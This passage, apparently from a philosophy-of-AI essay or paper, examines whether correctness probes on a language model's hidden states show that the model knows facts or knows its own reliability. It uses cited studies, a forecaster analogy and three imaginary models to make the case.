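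A probe that reads the difficulty of a question is harder to classify. Suppose a model uses an internal state to decide whether to hedge, and the state's value is high for questions people generally find hard. One such question is about an obscure village that appeared often in the model's training data. The model would answer it correctly, but the value is high, so the model hedges. If the state represents difficulty, it is accurate, and the model's mistake was to treat a hard question as one it could not answer. If it represents the model's own coming failure, the state itself is wrong. We have to decide what the state represents before we can say whether it is wrong, and a high AUROC is compatible with either interpretation.

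Questions like this one, where general difficulty doesn't match whether the model fails, are therefore the most informative. Ashuach and colleagues partly addressed this by testing probes on questions that only one of two models got right. In mathematics, a model's own states had no advantage on these questions, so general difficulty remains a good explanation of what probes find in that subject.

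In the third case, a state predicts failure but nothing in the model responds to it, so it carries information but fails the use criterion. It also can't misrepresent anything, because no later computation uses it as a sign of failure. It would count as knowledge only under the definition in terms of a linear observer.

Whether a model uses a signal depends on the task, however. A signal might have no effect when the model answers a trivia question but affect the confidence it states when a user asks how sure it is. A claim that the model never uses a signal therefore has to cover every task in which the signal might matter.

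In the fourth case, only a probe trained on outcomes that the model never saw can find the signal. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is nearly always wrong, so the forecaster reverses the tips and does well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they aren't his beliefs, and he continues to invest according to the original tips. In the same way, a state might reflect strong confidence in a popular misconception, and a probe trained on graded answers could learn that this kind of confidence precedes errors, but the link between the state and failure would exist only in the probe's weights.

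A probe isn't in the forecaster's position just because it needs labels, since researchers use labels to find even directions the model already relies on. One way to tell the difference is to test the probe on subjects for which it had no labels. When Seo and colleagues did this with a classifier on Llama-3-8B's states, its AUROC fell but stayed well above chance. Part of the original score probably came from what the classifier had learned about particular subjects, and part from something more general. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. Such a direction is less likely to be a product of the labels, although the model might still not use it.

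### Three senses of knowing

In ordinary speech, knowing a fact differs from knowing that one knows it, and both differ from being in a state from which someone else can learn the fact. For example, a patient's body can contain information about an infection that a doctor can get from a blood test before the patient knows about it.

Three imaginary models, each asked who won the 1968 award for Best Actor, show the difference between knowing a fact, knowing whether one knows it, and having a hidden state from which a probe can predict failure. The first reliably answers "Rod Steiger" however the user words the question, but gives its confidence as 50%. It seems to know the fact without knowing that it knows. The second can't name the winner, and it declines this and other questions it can't answer while answering those it can. It lacks the fact but has something like knowledge of its own ignorance.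 The third answers "Paul Newman" with 95% confidence while a probe on its hidden state predicts failure. An observer with the probe can tell that the answer is probably wrong, but nothing so far suggests that the model can.

A correctness probe directly shows only what an observer can tell from the model's hidden states. It is weak evidence of whether the model knows a particular fact, because its score doesn't identify an answer. The model's answers are better evidence, as are probes that rank candidate answers, like the one Gekhman and colleagues used. A high score before the model reasons may not even mean that it has an answer. Afzal and colleagues could predict Llama's success on Olympiad problems when it had probably not settled on an answer to most of them, so their probe may have detected that the model would be able to work the answer out.

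A correctness probe provides only a candidate signal that a model knows that it knows. The signal would have to track the model's own chances of answering correctly where these differ from the question's general difficulty. The model would also have to rely on the signal when it hedges, declines or states a confidence, so that a falsely low signal would make it decline a question it could have answered. A model that met both conditions would have something close to a belief about its own reliability. Whether that belief counts as knowledge depends on why it is right. The model would be right about itself only by luck if the signal were high just because the question is about geography and the model happened to know this particular capital.
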